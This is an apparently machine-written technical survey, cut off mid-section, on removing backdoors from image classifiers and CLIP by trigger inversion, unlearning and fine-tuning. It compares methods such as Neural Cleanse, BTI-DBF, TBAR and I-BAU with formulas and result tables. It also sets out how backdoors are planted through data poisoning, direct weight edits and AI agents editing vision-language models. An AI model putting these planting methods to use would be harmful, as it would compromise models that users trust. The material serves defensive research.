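# Removing backdoors from trained models by unlearning and by fine-tuning on clean data: accuracy costs and reliability

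## What a backdoor is and what counts as removing one

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect. Someone plants the behaviour on purpose, either during training or afterwards by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers, face recognition systems, speech recognisers and language models. In a language model, the trigger may be a word or phrase. Most of the evidence about removing backdoors comes from image classifiers.

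Backdoors are a problem because many people use models they did not train. They download a model from a public repository or pay another company to train one, and nobody can tell what the model will do just by reading its weights. Someone who suspects a backdoor can discard the model or try to repair it.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which attacked a system that recognises US traffic signs. The researchers copied some of the stop-sign pictures in its training data, added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to the sign in each copy, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. After ordinary training, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without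 the altered copies. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A customer who tested this network on ordinary pictures would not have noticed the backdoor, because none of those pictures had a sticker.

Here the yellow square is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target label, the wrong answer the attacker wants for triggered inputs. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) defines a trigger as any function that changes an input only slightly and makes the model return the target label with high probability, so a trigger need not be an object in the picture.

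Gu and colleagues considered an attacker who runs the training. The customer sends the data and the network design, and the attacker sends back the weights. This attacker can alter the data, the settings or the training code. A weaker attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only the data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues added about 50 doctored photographs to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000, without knowing the model or the rest of the data. The trained model then identified more than 90% of photographs containing the trigger as the person the attacker had chosen.

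An attacker can also plant a backdoor without any training, by editing a finished model's weights directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did this to classifiers in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, without needing the original training data. Their triggers worked at least 96% of the time on four datasets, and the edits lowered accuracy by about 3%. Such editing no longer requires an expert. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant backdoors in openly available vision-language models, which answer questions about images, for less than $30 per model. Because these attacks use no poisoned training examples, searching for such examples will not reveal them.

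When the attacker works through the data, the poisoning rate is the fraction of training examples that are altered. Chen and colleagues used a rate below one in ten thousand. Tests of defences mostly use much higher rates. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that rates of 1% and 5% were the most common.

In dirty-label poisoning the attacker adds the trigger and also changes the label, as with the stop signs, and anyone who looks at the altered pictures can see that the labels are wrong. In clean-label poisoning the label stays correct, so the trigger goes only onto pictures that already belong to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that adding the trigger alone was mostly ineffective, with only one class getting above 50% attack success even at 25% poisoning. A model can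 already recognise a bird from its features, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. The attack worked once they distorted the pictures slightly, which made the bird hard to recognise and left the trigger as the easier cue. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks still need higher poisoning rates and succeed less often than dirty-label attacks. Defence papers largely leave them out, so most published results on removal concern dirty-label attacks.

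### Four attacks that recur in tests

BadNets, named after the paper by Gu and colleagues, pastes the same small patch onto every image. Blended (Chen and colleagues) mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image. The triggered image is α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the original, k is the pattern (a Hello Kitty cartoon, for instance) and α is the pattern's share. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the whole image with a slight, smooth, fixed warp instead of adding anything to it. People trying to tell warped images from ordinary ones were wrong 28% of the time, compared with less than 8% for four earlier kinds of trigger. Input-Aware, from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), uses a second network to draw a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image does not work on another.

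An attacker needs access only to the training data to plant a BadNets or Blended backdoor, but must control the training itself to plant a WaNet or Input-Aware one. The kind of trigger also matters for repair. A defender can use optimisation to search for one small patch that fools the model (trigger inversion), but WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors have no such patch.

Defence papers test BadNets and Blended most often, and Abad and colleagues regard this reliance on old attacks as a weakness of the field. The criticism is fair, but an old attack can still be hard to defend against. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 12 attacks against 16 defences in *BackdoorBench* and found that most defences handled BadNets easily but did much worse against Blended.

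### What the defender has and lacks

The defender usually has the model's weights and a small clean set of examples that they trust. In BackdoorBench, the fine-tuning defences get 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Even this may be generous, because Abad and colleagues, in their survey, describe access to the original clean training data as unrealistic for models from public repositories. They suggest that fresh examples of the same kind are a fairer assumption.

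*Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) describes a defender who does not know the trigger, the target label, or how the attacker planted the backdoor. The defender usually lacks the full training data too, and often does not know whether the model has a backdoor.

With the full data and enough computing power, the defender could discard the weights and train a new model on clean examples. That model would never have learned the backdoor, so it is a natural reference for judging a repaired model, which should do about as well on ordinary inputs and respond to the trigger in about the same way. But training a large network could take weeks on many processors even in 2017, as Gu and colleagues noted, which is why people download models. Retraining on the original data would also plant the backdoor again unless somebody first found and removed the poisoned examples.

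Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model, usually on a smaller set of data. It takes far less computation than training from scratch, often a few hours on one processor. People mostly use it to adapt a model to a new task, and a backdoor can partly survive the process. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and retrained its last layers to recognise Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network adapted in the same way from a model without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2% respectively.

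An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually by optimisation, so that a model gets it wrong. Models that nobody has tampered with have this weakness too. Sometimes a single alteration works on many images and then closely resembles a trigger. So a defender who finds a pattern that pushes images towards one label has not yet shown that anybody planted it.

### Measuring a repair

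Let D be a set of test images. For an image x with true label y, let f(x) be the model's answer and T(x) be x with the trigger added. Let t be the target label, and let D′ be the images in D whose true label is not t. The three measures below use this notation.

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : f(x) = y\}|}{|D|}$$

$$\text{attack success rate (ASR)} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D' : f(T(x)) = t\}|}{|D'|}$$

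$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D' : f(T(x)) = y\}|}{|D'|}$$

The ASR excludes images from the target class because the target label is correct for them. If they were included, a model with perfect accuracy and no backdoor would score 10% on a test set with ten equal classes. *DHBE* (2023), on erasing backdoors without any data, also excludes images that the model misclassified before the trigger was added, so small differences in ASR between papers may come from which images they count.

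Take a test set of 10,000 images in ten equal classes. Of these, 9,000 lie outside the target class and count for the ASR. Suppose a repair gives these results:

| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 8,820 of 9,000 (98%) | 270 of 9,000 (3%) |
| Clean accuracy | 9,300 of 10,000 (93%) | 9,150 of 10,000 (91.5%) |
| Robust accuracy | at most 180 of 9,000 (2%) | 7,200 of 9,000 (80%) |

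The fall in ASR from 98% to 3% means that the planted trigger now rarely works. Whether 3% is low enough depends on how often a clean model would mislabel the same images as the target. If a clean model got 7% of the 9,000 images wrong and its 630 errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would assign the target label to about 70 images, or 0.8%. The repaired model does so for almost four times as many. A trigger can also disturb a clean model by covering part of the picture, so *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) measures a clean model's ASR on the same triggered images and looks at the difference.

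A low ASR also does not prove that the backdoor is gone. Riaz and Yu deliberately built models whose trigger seldom worked but which still leaned towards the target label. A more basic problem is that computing the ASR requires the trigger. Researchers have it because they planted the backdoor themselves, but the defender of a suspect model does not. Clean accuracy is the only one of the three measures that this defender can compute directly.

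Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points, a net loss of 150 correctly classified images. This may be mild, but an average does not show how the errors are spread across classes. If all 150 belonged to one class of 1,000 images, accuracy on that class would drop from 93% to 78%. In the traffic-sign experiment, planting the backdoor, rather than removing it, had a similar effect. With the yellow-square trigger, average accuracy fell by 0.7 points, while accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%.

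Robust accuracy shows whether triggered images that no longer get the target label get their true label instead. In the example, 7,200 get their true label and 270 still get the target label, which leaves 1,530 (17%) with some other wrong label. A car using this model would seldom mistake the stop sign for a speed limit sign, but it might mistake it for a warning sign. ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 1, and Wu and colleagues use the gap below 1 to judge how well a repair restores correct answers. Across their four datasets, the gap grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 with ten to Tiny ImageNet with 200. Robust accuracy also has a limitation, because a trigger that hides part of the image will cause some wrong answers even in a clean model.

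Wu and colleagues also report a single score, the defence effectiveness rate. It is the drop in ASR minus the drop in clean accuracy, plus 1, all divided by 2, with a rise in either counted as a drop of zero. The repair above scores (0.95 − 0.015 + 1)/2, or about 0.97. An untouched model scores 0.5. A ruined model that gives every image the same non-target label would have 10% clean accuracy and an ASR of zero, and it would score 0.575, slightly better than the untouched model. The score is useful for ranking methods, but it can't replace separate figures for ASR and clean accuracy.

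Removal therefore has two requirements. The planted behaviour must go, so that triggered inputs get the answers a clean model would give, and the model must stay as useful on ordinary inputs as it was before. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, because ruining the model disables the backdoor and leaving it untouched preserves its accuracy.

How strictly to apply these two criteria is partly a matter of judgement. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) requires an ASR of about zero with accuracy maintained, while the tests in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* allow a defence to reduce clean accuracy by up to 5%. Many papers do not give enough information to apply both criteria. The survey by Abad and colleagues found that an ASR was reported for about 65% of defences from AI conferences and 80% from security conferences, but clean accuracy was reported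 for only 48% and 39%, respectively.

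## Recovering the trigger and training the model to ignore it

A defender who knew the trigger could add it to clean images and train the model to label them correctly anyway. The defender of a suspect model doesn't know the trigger, but can use the model to search for a pattern that has the same effect. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) combined such a search with a short round of retraining. Many later methods keep these two steps but change how one or both work.

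### Searching for a small trigger

It takes a large change to make an ordinary classifier label every picture a speed-limit sign. If an attacker has backdoored the classifier to give that label, adding the trigger is enough. The smallest change that sends all images to the target label is therefore no larger than the trigger, which attackers usually keep small to avoid notice. So the defender looks for a label that an unusually small change can produce on all images.

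Wang and colleagues assume that a trigger covers part of the image, fully or faintly, with a fixed pattern:

$$A(x, m, \Delta)_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here x is the original image, i and j give the position of a pixel, and c is its colour channel. The pattern Δ holds the trigger's colours. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel unchanged and 1 replaces it completely. A BadNets patch has a mask of 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, while a Blended trigger mixed in at 10% has a mask of 0.1 everywhere. Because the mask values are continuous, the defender can optimise them by gradient descent.

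For each label t, the defender keeps the model's weights fixed and looks for the mask and pattern that solve

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

X is a set of clean images. The loss ℓ (cross-entropy) is small when the model gives label t a high probability, so the first term favours patterns that make the model predict t. The second term adds up the values in the mask and penalises large ones. Without it, the search could cover every picture with a speed-limit sign, which would work on any model. The weight λ balances the two terms. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the pattern still sent more than 99% of the clean images to label t.

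The result is one mask size for each label, and the defender then checks whether any of them is abnormally small. Suppose a model with ten labels gives mask sizes of 15, 88, 92, 95, 97, 100, 103, 105, 110 and 114. The check has four steps:

1. Find the median size, which is 98.5.
2. Find how far each size lies from the median, and take the median of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation, here 6.5. One extreme value barely affects it.
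3. Multiply it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. This gives 9.64.
4. Divide each label's distance from the median by 9.64 to get its anomaly index.

The label with a mask of 15 has an index of 83.5/9.64, or about 8.7. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so they would flag this one. The label with the next smallest mask, 88, has an index of 1.1.

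They tried this on six backdoored models. Four had BadNets patches and recognised handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) or faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). The other two recognised faces and had backdoors from the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs a trigger to excite chosen neurons strongly and then retrains the model. The highest index was above 3 in all six backdoored models and below 2 in all the clean versions.

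The search also flagged some labels that had no backdoor, including 23 of the 1,283 in YouTube Face. Chance alone would produce about 29, since about 2.3% of values in a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations below the median. Unlearning the patterns found for these labels did little harm, reducing accuracy by less than 1%.

The recovered trigger may look different from the planted one, because the search finds a small change to the image that activates the backdoor, whether or not it matches the attacker's. In the digit model, the recovered trigger sat in the same corner as the planted square and had a mask size of 12 instead of 16. In Trojan Square, one of the Trojan Attack models, it appeared in a different part of the image and had a mask size of 311 instead of 3,481. Every recovered trigger still fooled its model more than 97.5% of the time.

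### Retraining with the recovered trigger

In the unlearning step, the defender adds the recovered trigger to some clean images, keeps their true labels, and trains the model briefly on the mixture. The trigger reliably predicted the target label during the attacker's training but doesn't predict any label in the new data, so training weakens the model's association between the trigger and the target label.

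Wang and colleagues took a 10% sample of the original training data, added the trigger to a fifth of it, and trained each model on the result for one epoch (one pass through the data). For PubFig, which has only 5,850 training images, they used the full set. As a control, they also trained each model on the same images with no trigger added. The ASR below is for the attacker's original trigger, and all figures are percentages.

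| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after clean images only | ASR before | ASR after unlearning | ASR after clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 99.9 | 0.6 | 93.4 |
| GTSRB | 96.5 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 97.4 | 0.1 | 95.7 |
| YouTube Face | 97.5 | 97.9 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 6.7 | 95.1 |
| PubFig | 95.7 | 97.4 | 97.7 | 97.0 | 6.1 | 93.3 |
| Trojan Square | 70.8 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 99.9 | 3.7 | 10.9 |
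| Trojan Watermark | 71.4 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For the four BadNets models, one epoch of training on clean images alone left the attack success rate above 93%, while adding the recovered trigger brought it below 7%. For the Trojan Attack models, clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor's effect.

The control also helps explain the changes in accuracy. The traffic-sign model lost 3.6 percentage points after unlearning but 4.5 points after training on clean images alone, so the loss probably came from retraining on a small sample, not from the trigger. The PubFig and Trojan models also gained accuracy whether or not the retraining images included the trigger.

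These are good results, but the conditions favoured the defender. The triggers were small and fixed, and the defender had at least a tenth of the original training data, which people who download a model rarely have.

### Pushing the model away from the target label

*Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) changed both steps. Its method, BAERASER, trains generator networks that produce a range of candidate triggers for each label. It keeps only those that fool the model on most of a batch of images, because an ordinary adversarial example usually works on only one image.

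The unlearning step then uses gradient ascent, which means changing the weights to make a loss larger. The stamp-and-relabel step of Neural Cleanse teaches the model the right answer for a triggered image. Gradient ascent only pushes it away from the target label. The full objective, which the defender minimises, is

$$\alpha\big[\ell(f_\theta(x_c), y_c) - \ell(f_\theta(x_b), t)\big] + \beta \sum_k \omega_k\, |\theta_k - \theta_{0,k}|$$

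Here x_c is a clean image with true label y_c, x_b is an image with a recovered trigger for label t, and θ₀ is the value of the weights θ before unlearning. Because of the minus sign, training increases the loss on the target label. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so training on this term alone could keep increasing that loss while destroying the model's accuracy. The clean-image term and the last term, which penalises changes to the weights, counteract this. The factor ω_k makes the penalty heavier for weights that matter more for classifying clean images.

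Liu and colleagues gave each defence clean images equal to 5% of a dataset and tested three attacks with three trigger sizes each. On CIFAR-10, BAERASER reduced the average ASR from 99.3% to 8.2%, while a defence that recovered triggers and then fine-tuned in the ordinary way left it at 45.5%. However, BAERASER reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.9% to 74.7%. The average loss across all four datasets was smaller, at 4.3 points, because accuracy fell by less than one point on each of the two easiest datasets.

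The balance between α and β strongly affects both attack success rate and accuracy. Against the Trojan Attack on CIFAR-10, a weak penalty gave an attack success rate of 4.4% and an accuracy of 62.8%, while a strong penalty gave 30.4% and 75.6%. A defender who doesn't know the true trigger can measure only accuracy, and would be tempted to choose the strong penalty, which leaves more of the backdoor in place.

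### Separating the ordinary features first

Neural Cleanse needs a formula for the trigger and a separate search for every label. BTI-DBF, the method Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, needs neither. It first uses the defender's clean images to identify which of the model's internal features matter for ordinary classification, then treats the rest as suspect.

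They split the network into an early part S_a, which turns an image into a list of features, and a final part S_b, which turns the features into a label. A mask m, this time over features instead of pixels, solves

$$\min_m \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\ell\big(S_b(S_a(x) \odot m), y\big) - \ell\big(S_b(S_a(x) \odot (1-m)), y\big)\Big]$$

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. The model should classify clean images correctly from the selected features alone and badly from the remaining features.

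The defender next trains a generator G, a network that takes an image and returns an altered copy:

$$\min_G \sum_x \Big[\big\lVert (S_a(x) - S_a(G(x))) \odot m \big\rVert - \big\lVert (S_a(x) - S_a(G(x))) \odot (1-m) \big\rVert\Big]$$

The altered copy that G makes of each image must stay within a distance τ of the original. The image's ordinary features should barely change, while its other features should change as much as possible. If the backdoor uses those other features, the altered images should activate it, and the label the model gives them most often is probably the target. Because G can alter each image differently, it can imitate warps and input-specific triggers, which a fixed mask and pattern can't.

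To unlearn the backdoor, Xu and colleagues train the model to classify both x and G(x) correctly and to produce similar features for the two. They repeat the search and the unlearning five times. With 5% of the training images, this reduced the ASR below 10% for every attack they tried on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 100-class part of ImageNet, a large photo collection. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points in every case. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of the WaNet backdoor fell from 99.6% to 0.9%, and the model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 90.8%.

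The repeated rounds were essential against some attacks. Without them, the BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 kept an ASR of 21.5%, compared with 1.4% with them. For BppAttack, whose trigger is a slight reduction in the number of colours, the ASR was 42.3% without repetition and 5.0% with it. Xu and colleagues also identified WaNet's target label in 100% of trials when they took the features from the 17th and last layer, but in only 20% when they used the 11th.

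### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, begin by making the backdoor stronger. They fine-tune the suspect model on triggered images paired with the target label and record how the weights change. If θ_b are the suspect weights and θ_{b+t} the weights after this extra training, the change is

$$\hat\tau = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b$$

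They then move the original weights in the opposite direction, giving a purified model with weights

$$\hat\theta = \theta_b - \alpha\,\hat\tau$$

Abdelraheem and colleagues' method, TBAR, relies on the idea that adding a skill and adding a backdoor change a large model's weights in nearly separate directions, so the defender can subtract the backdoor's change and keep the skill's. The number α controls how much to subtract, and they choose it by trying several values on validation data. They tested TBAR mainly on CLIP, a widely used model that learns to match pictures with captions.

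In the first experiments, the defender knew the trigger and had 2,000 triggered examples. Across three datasets and three attacks, TBAR reduced the attack success rate to below 2% and kept about 96% of the clean accuracy on average. A direction learned from a backdoored ImageNet model also worked on models trained on other datasets with the same trigger, although in the worst case accuracy fell from 74.8% to 62.9%.

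When the trigger is unknown, the defender recovers a substitute with the existing tool DECREE, which looks for the smallest patch that makes CLIP represent all images in nearly the same way. The defender then checks which label CLIP gives the patched images, builds triggered examples from the patch, and applies TBAR as before. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR, in percent, for the smaller of two CLIP models.

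| Attack | Before repair | True trigger known | Trigger recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 61.69 / 84.48 | 59.28 / 0.38 | 60.29 / 0.33 |
| Blended | 61.39 / 99.67 | 60.46 / 0.09 | 55.56 / 0.90 |
| WaNet | 61.32 / 93.12 | 60.14 / 0.05 | 56.85 / 0.64 |

Not knowing the trigger didn't reduce accuracy for BadNets, but reduced it by 3 to 5 points for Blended and WaNet. The WaNet result is surprising because a patch looks nothing like a warp. Part of the reason may be that the experiments used a simplified WaNet, without the original attack's extra training to make the model ignore other warps. On the larger CLIP model, training with the recovered triggers removed the Blended and WaNet backdoors with almost no loss of accuracy, but left BadNets with an ASR of 15.3%.

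Plain gradient ascent was less reliable with recovered triggers. On the smaller model, it left ASRs of 76.4% for Blended and 35.7% for WaNet. Even with the true trigger, it worked well for one or two epochs, but further training often caused sharp drops in accuracy. Subtracting a fixed direction gives the defender a single number to tune, α, and in one test changing it by 10% either way hardly affected the ASR.

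This approach fails if the search finds no trigger. DECREE failed to detect BadCLIP, an attack whose patch is optimised for CLIP, so Abdelraheem and colleagues have no result for BadCLIP with an unknown trigger. When given the true trigger, TBAR could remove the backdoor, reducing BadCLIP's ASR on the larger model from 99.97% to 0.14%.

### Where the search fails

Xu and colleagues also measured the percentage of trials in which Neural Cleanse identified the right target label. For CIFAR-10, they trained ten models per attack with different target labels and ran the search five times on each model.

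| Attack | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | GTSRB (43 classes) | ImageNet subset (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Blended | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| WaNet | 16 | 36 | 20 |
| Input-Aware | 18 | 22 | 18 |
| BppAttack | 16 | 18 | 4 |

Neural Cleanse succeeds when a fixed mask and pattern can reproduce the trigger and mostly fails otherwise. The 16% on CIFAR-10 is only slightly better than the 10% expected from random guessing. BTI-DBF found the right label in at least 94% of trials in every cell of this table.

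Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, had already objected that earlier searches assume that triggers are fixed patterns in the image and so miss triggers such as a change of artistic style. Their method, FeatureRE, searches among the model's internal features. In Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, its success at identifying the target label did not always match its success at removing the backdoor. It identified WaNet's target label in only 18% of trials but reduced WaNet's ASR to 0.02%. For BadNets, it found the label in 82% of trials but left an ASR of 35.4%.

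With a large trigger, the search may still work, but the mask for the target label no longer stands out. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, Wang and colleagues could no longer flag the target label once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or about a fifth of the image. The limit was 18% of the image for MNIST and 39% for YouTube Face. Larger triggers can be detected when the model has more classes, because reaching a label that isn't the target then takes a larger change.

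The anomaly index also works only when most labels have no backdoor. When Wang and colleagues gave separate backdoors to more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels, the index stopped working because small masks were no longer unusual. The searches still recovered the right triggers. Unlearning the recovered pattern for every label, flagged or not, reduced the average ASR to 2.8% even when all 43 labels had backdoors. A defender with few classes can therefore skip the flagging step.

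Searching for a trigger label by label is slow when a model has many classes. The search took 14.6 seconds per label on YouTube Face, or 5.2 hours in total, and up to 17 days on the largest models. Stopping early and finishing only the most suspicious labels cut the YouTube Face time to 1.3 hours. A backdoor that works only on images from one class takes even longer to find, because the defender must search every pair of source and target labels. BTI-DBF avoids scanning the labels and took about a minute on CIFAR-10.

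BTI-DBF relies on the backdoor using different features from ordinary classification. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* that it recovers triggers poorly when an attack entangles the two sets of features. However, Xu and colleagues tested two attacks designed to blur this separation, and the ASR stayed below 2% after repair. The groups may disagree because they chose different attacks.

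### How failure shows when the true trigger is unknown

A defender without the true trigger cannot compute any of the ASR figures above, and can judge the model only by mask sizes, recovered patterns and clean accuracy.

If no label stands out, the model may be clean, or its trigger may be of a kind that the search can't represent. Even a successful search may give a weak signal. Abdelraheem and colleagues compared the patches that DECREE recovered from clean and backdoored versions of the smaller CLIP model. The mask size was 14.7% of the maximum for the clean model, 2.1% for the model backdoored with BadNets, and 9.2% for the one backdoored with WaNet. A defender without a clean model for comparison might well have missed the WaNet backdoor.

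A conspicuous pattern may have nothing to do with the attack. In another test by Abdelraheem and colleagues, the trigger was a faint wave of stripes and the target label was "banana". The recovered patch made the backdoored model classify every image as "television", but it did the same to the original, clean CLIP, so the search had found a weakness that existed before the attack. Repeating the search might not have exposed the mistake, since the weakness was real. The researchers found the true target by comparing the two models' scores on patched images, where the score for "banana" had shifted the most. Unlearning then reduced the ASR from 99.0% to 5.4%, and accuracy from 61.4% to 55.4%. The comparison requires a trusted version of the same model, which exists for CLIP but often not for a model from an unknown source.

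Checking whether the recovered trigger still works is an obvious but weak test of the repair, because the repair targeted exactly that pattern. Wang and colleagues also tried pruning, or switching off the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger. In the Trojan Square model, pruning 30% of the neurons in one layer reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

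Abdelraheem and colleagues allow for this gap when they choose α. The true ASR kept falling after the recovered trigger had stopped working, so they typically continue for ten more steps. They stop earlier if clean accuracy falls below a set percentage of its starting value (90% for the smaller model). The extra steps give up some accuracy to guard against a backdoor that the defender can't measure.

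Searching the purified model again from the beginning is more informative. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all leading to the same traffic-sign label. One round of search and unlearning neutralized only one of them, and it took three rounds to bring the attack success rate of all nine below 5%. If the new search finds a small mask, the repair is incomplete, but finding none doesn't prove that the repair is complete, because the search may have missed an alternative trigger or may be unable to find that kind of trigger at all.

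The model may also have a residual backdoor that no longer shows in its answers. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) found that models purified with BTI-DBF quickly regained a high attack success rate after brief retraining on a few triggered examples, while models that had unlearned the true trigger did not.

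## Unlearning when the trigger cannot be recovered

When the defender cannot recover the trigger, they can still try to unlearn the backdoor. In adversarial unlearning, the defender finds small changes to clean images that make the model misclassify them, then trains the model to resist those changes, expecting this to weaken its response to the trigger as well. In forget-then-relearn methods, the defender trains the model until it fails at its ordinary task, then retrains it on clean data in the hope that only the ordinary task comes back.

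### Training against one perturbation for all images

A trigger normally works on many different images, so Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, look for a single perturbation δ that fools the model on all of the defender's clean images at once. Their method, I-BAU, tries to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le C} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

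The inner step (max) keeps the weights θ fixed and looks for the perturbation, no larger than C, that most increases the loss on the true labels. The outer step (min) changes the weights so that the model classifies the altered images correctly. Adversarial training, the usual way to make a model resist adversarial examples, has the same form but finds a separate perturbation for each image.

I-BAU searches for a perturbation that causes any wrong prediction, whereas Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each label. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the target label, and I-BAU still applies when an attacker has planted backdoors for many labels.

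When Zeng and colleagues simply alternated the two steps 20 times on a model with a BadNets backdoor, the ASR fell slowly and erratically, and it varied widely between runs. One reason is that the standard tool for finding a shared perturbation adds up perturbations made for individual images, and these can cancel out. Another is that plain alternation treats the perturbation as fixed while the weights change. That would be justified if the inner step had found the worst possible perturbation and the loss were convex, but in practice the search stops before finding it.

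I-BAU adds a correction for this. Write H(δ, θ) for the average loss above and δ(θ) for the perturbation that the inner step finds for weights θ. The full gradient for the outer step, which Zeng and colleagues call the implicit hypergradient, is

$$\nabla_\theta H\big(\delta(\theta),\theta\big) = \frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial H}{\partial \delta}$$

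Plain alternation uses only the first term. The second accounts for how the perturbation itself would shift if the weights changed. It vanishes when small changes to δ no longer affect the loss, so it matters when the inner search is unfinished. To estimate dδ/dθ, the researchers use

$$\frac{d\delta}{d\theta} \approx -\left(\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial \delta^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial \delta\, \partial \theta}$$

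and approximate the result with a few rounds of an iterative solver, which avoids inverting a very large matrix. With this correction, a single outer step was often enough to disable a backdoor with one target label.

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. For seven of the attacks, they poisoned 20% of the training data and gave the defender 5,000 clean images. On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from at least 98% to between 3% and 18%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. On GTSRB, the ASR fell to about 5% or less and accuracy rose slightly. They treated an ASR near 10% on CIFAR-10 as no worse than guessing. This standard is lenient because a clean model's ASR is usually much lower.

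They then reduced the number of clean images for one CIFAR-10 model with a Trojan Attack backdoor, 84.9% accuracy and an ASR of almost 100%.

| Clean images | Accuracy after I-BAU (%) | ASR after I-BAU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 83.6 | 3.4 |
| 2,500 | 82.2 | 7.0 |
| 500 | 80.1 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 76.9 | 4.0 |

The ASR stayed low even with 100 images, but accuracy dropped by 8 points. On a CIFAR-10 model with seven triggers for seven different labels, I-BAU reduced the average ASR to 13.0%, but accuracy fell from 86.0% to 77.4%.

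Later tests by other groups were less favourable. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, applied I-BAU to seven backdoored models trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. ASR still averaged 86.2% afterwards, and no attack fell below 70%. They suspect that the method works poorly with many classes, although it had worked on the 43 classes of GTSRB with a different network.

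### Ignoring perturbations that have nothing to do with the backdoor

I-BAU assumes that the same perturbation fools the model on every image, which isn't true of triggers that vary from image to image. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) goes back to separate perturbations for each image, but trains the model to resist only some of them.

Wei and colleagues start from the fact that an image with a working trigger is an adversarial example, provided the trigger is no larger than the allowed perturbation. A model that resisted every perturbation of that size would therefore resist the trigger too. But most of a model's adversarial examples have no connection with the backdoor. They found that plain adversarial training reduced accuracy considerably while the attack success rate (ASR) fluctuated.

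The defender can narrow the set of altered images by keeping a copy of the original suspect model. If the backdoor still works on a triggered image after some repair, the original and repaired models both give that image the same wrong label, the target label. Wei and colleagues call an image that gets the same wrong label from both models a shared adversarial example. The defender can ignore an altered image that fools only the repaired model, or fools the two models in different ways, because it can't be a triggered image on which the original backdoor still works.

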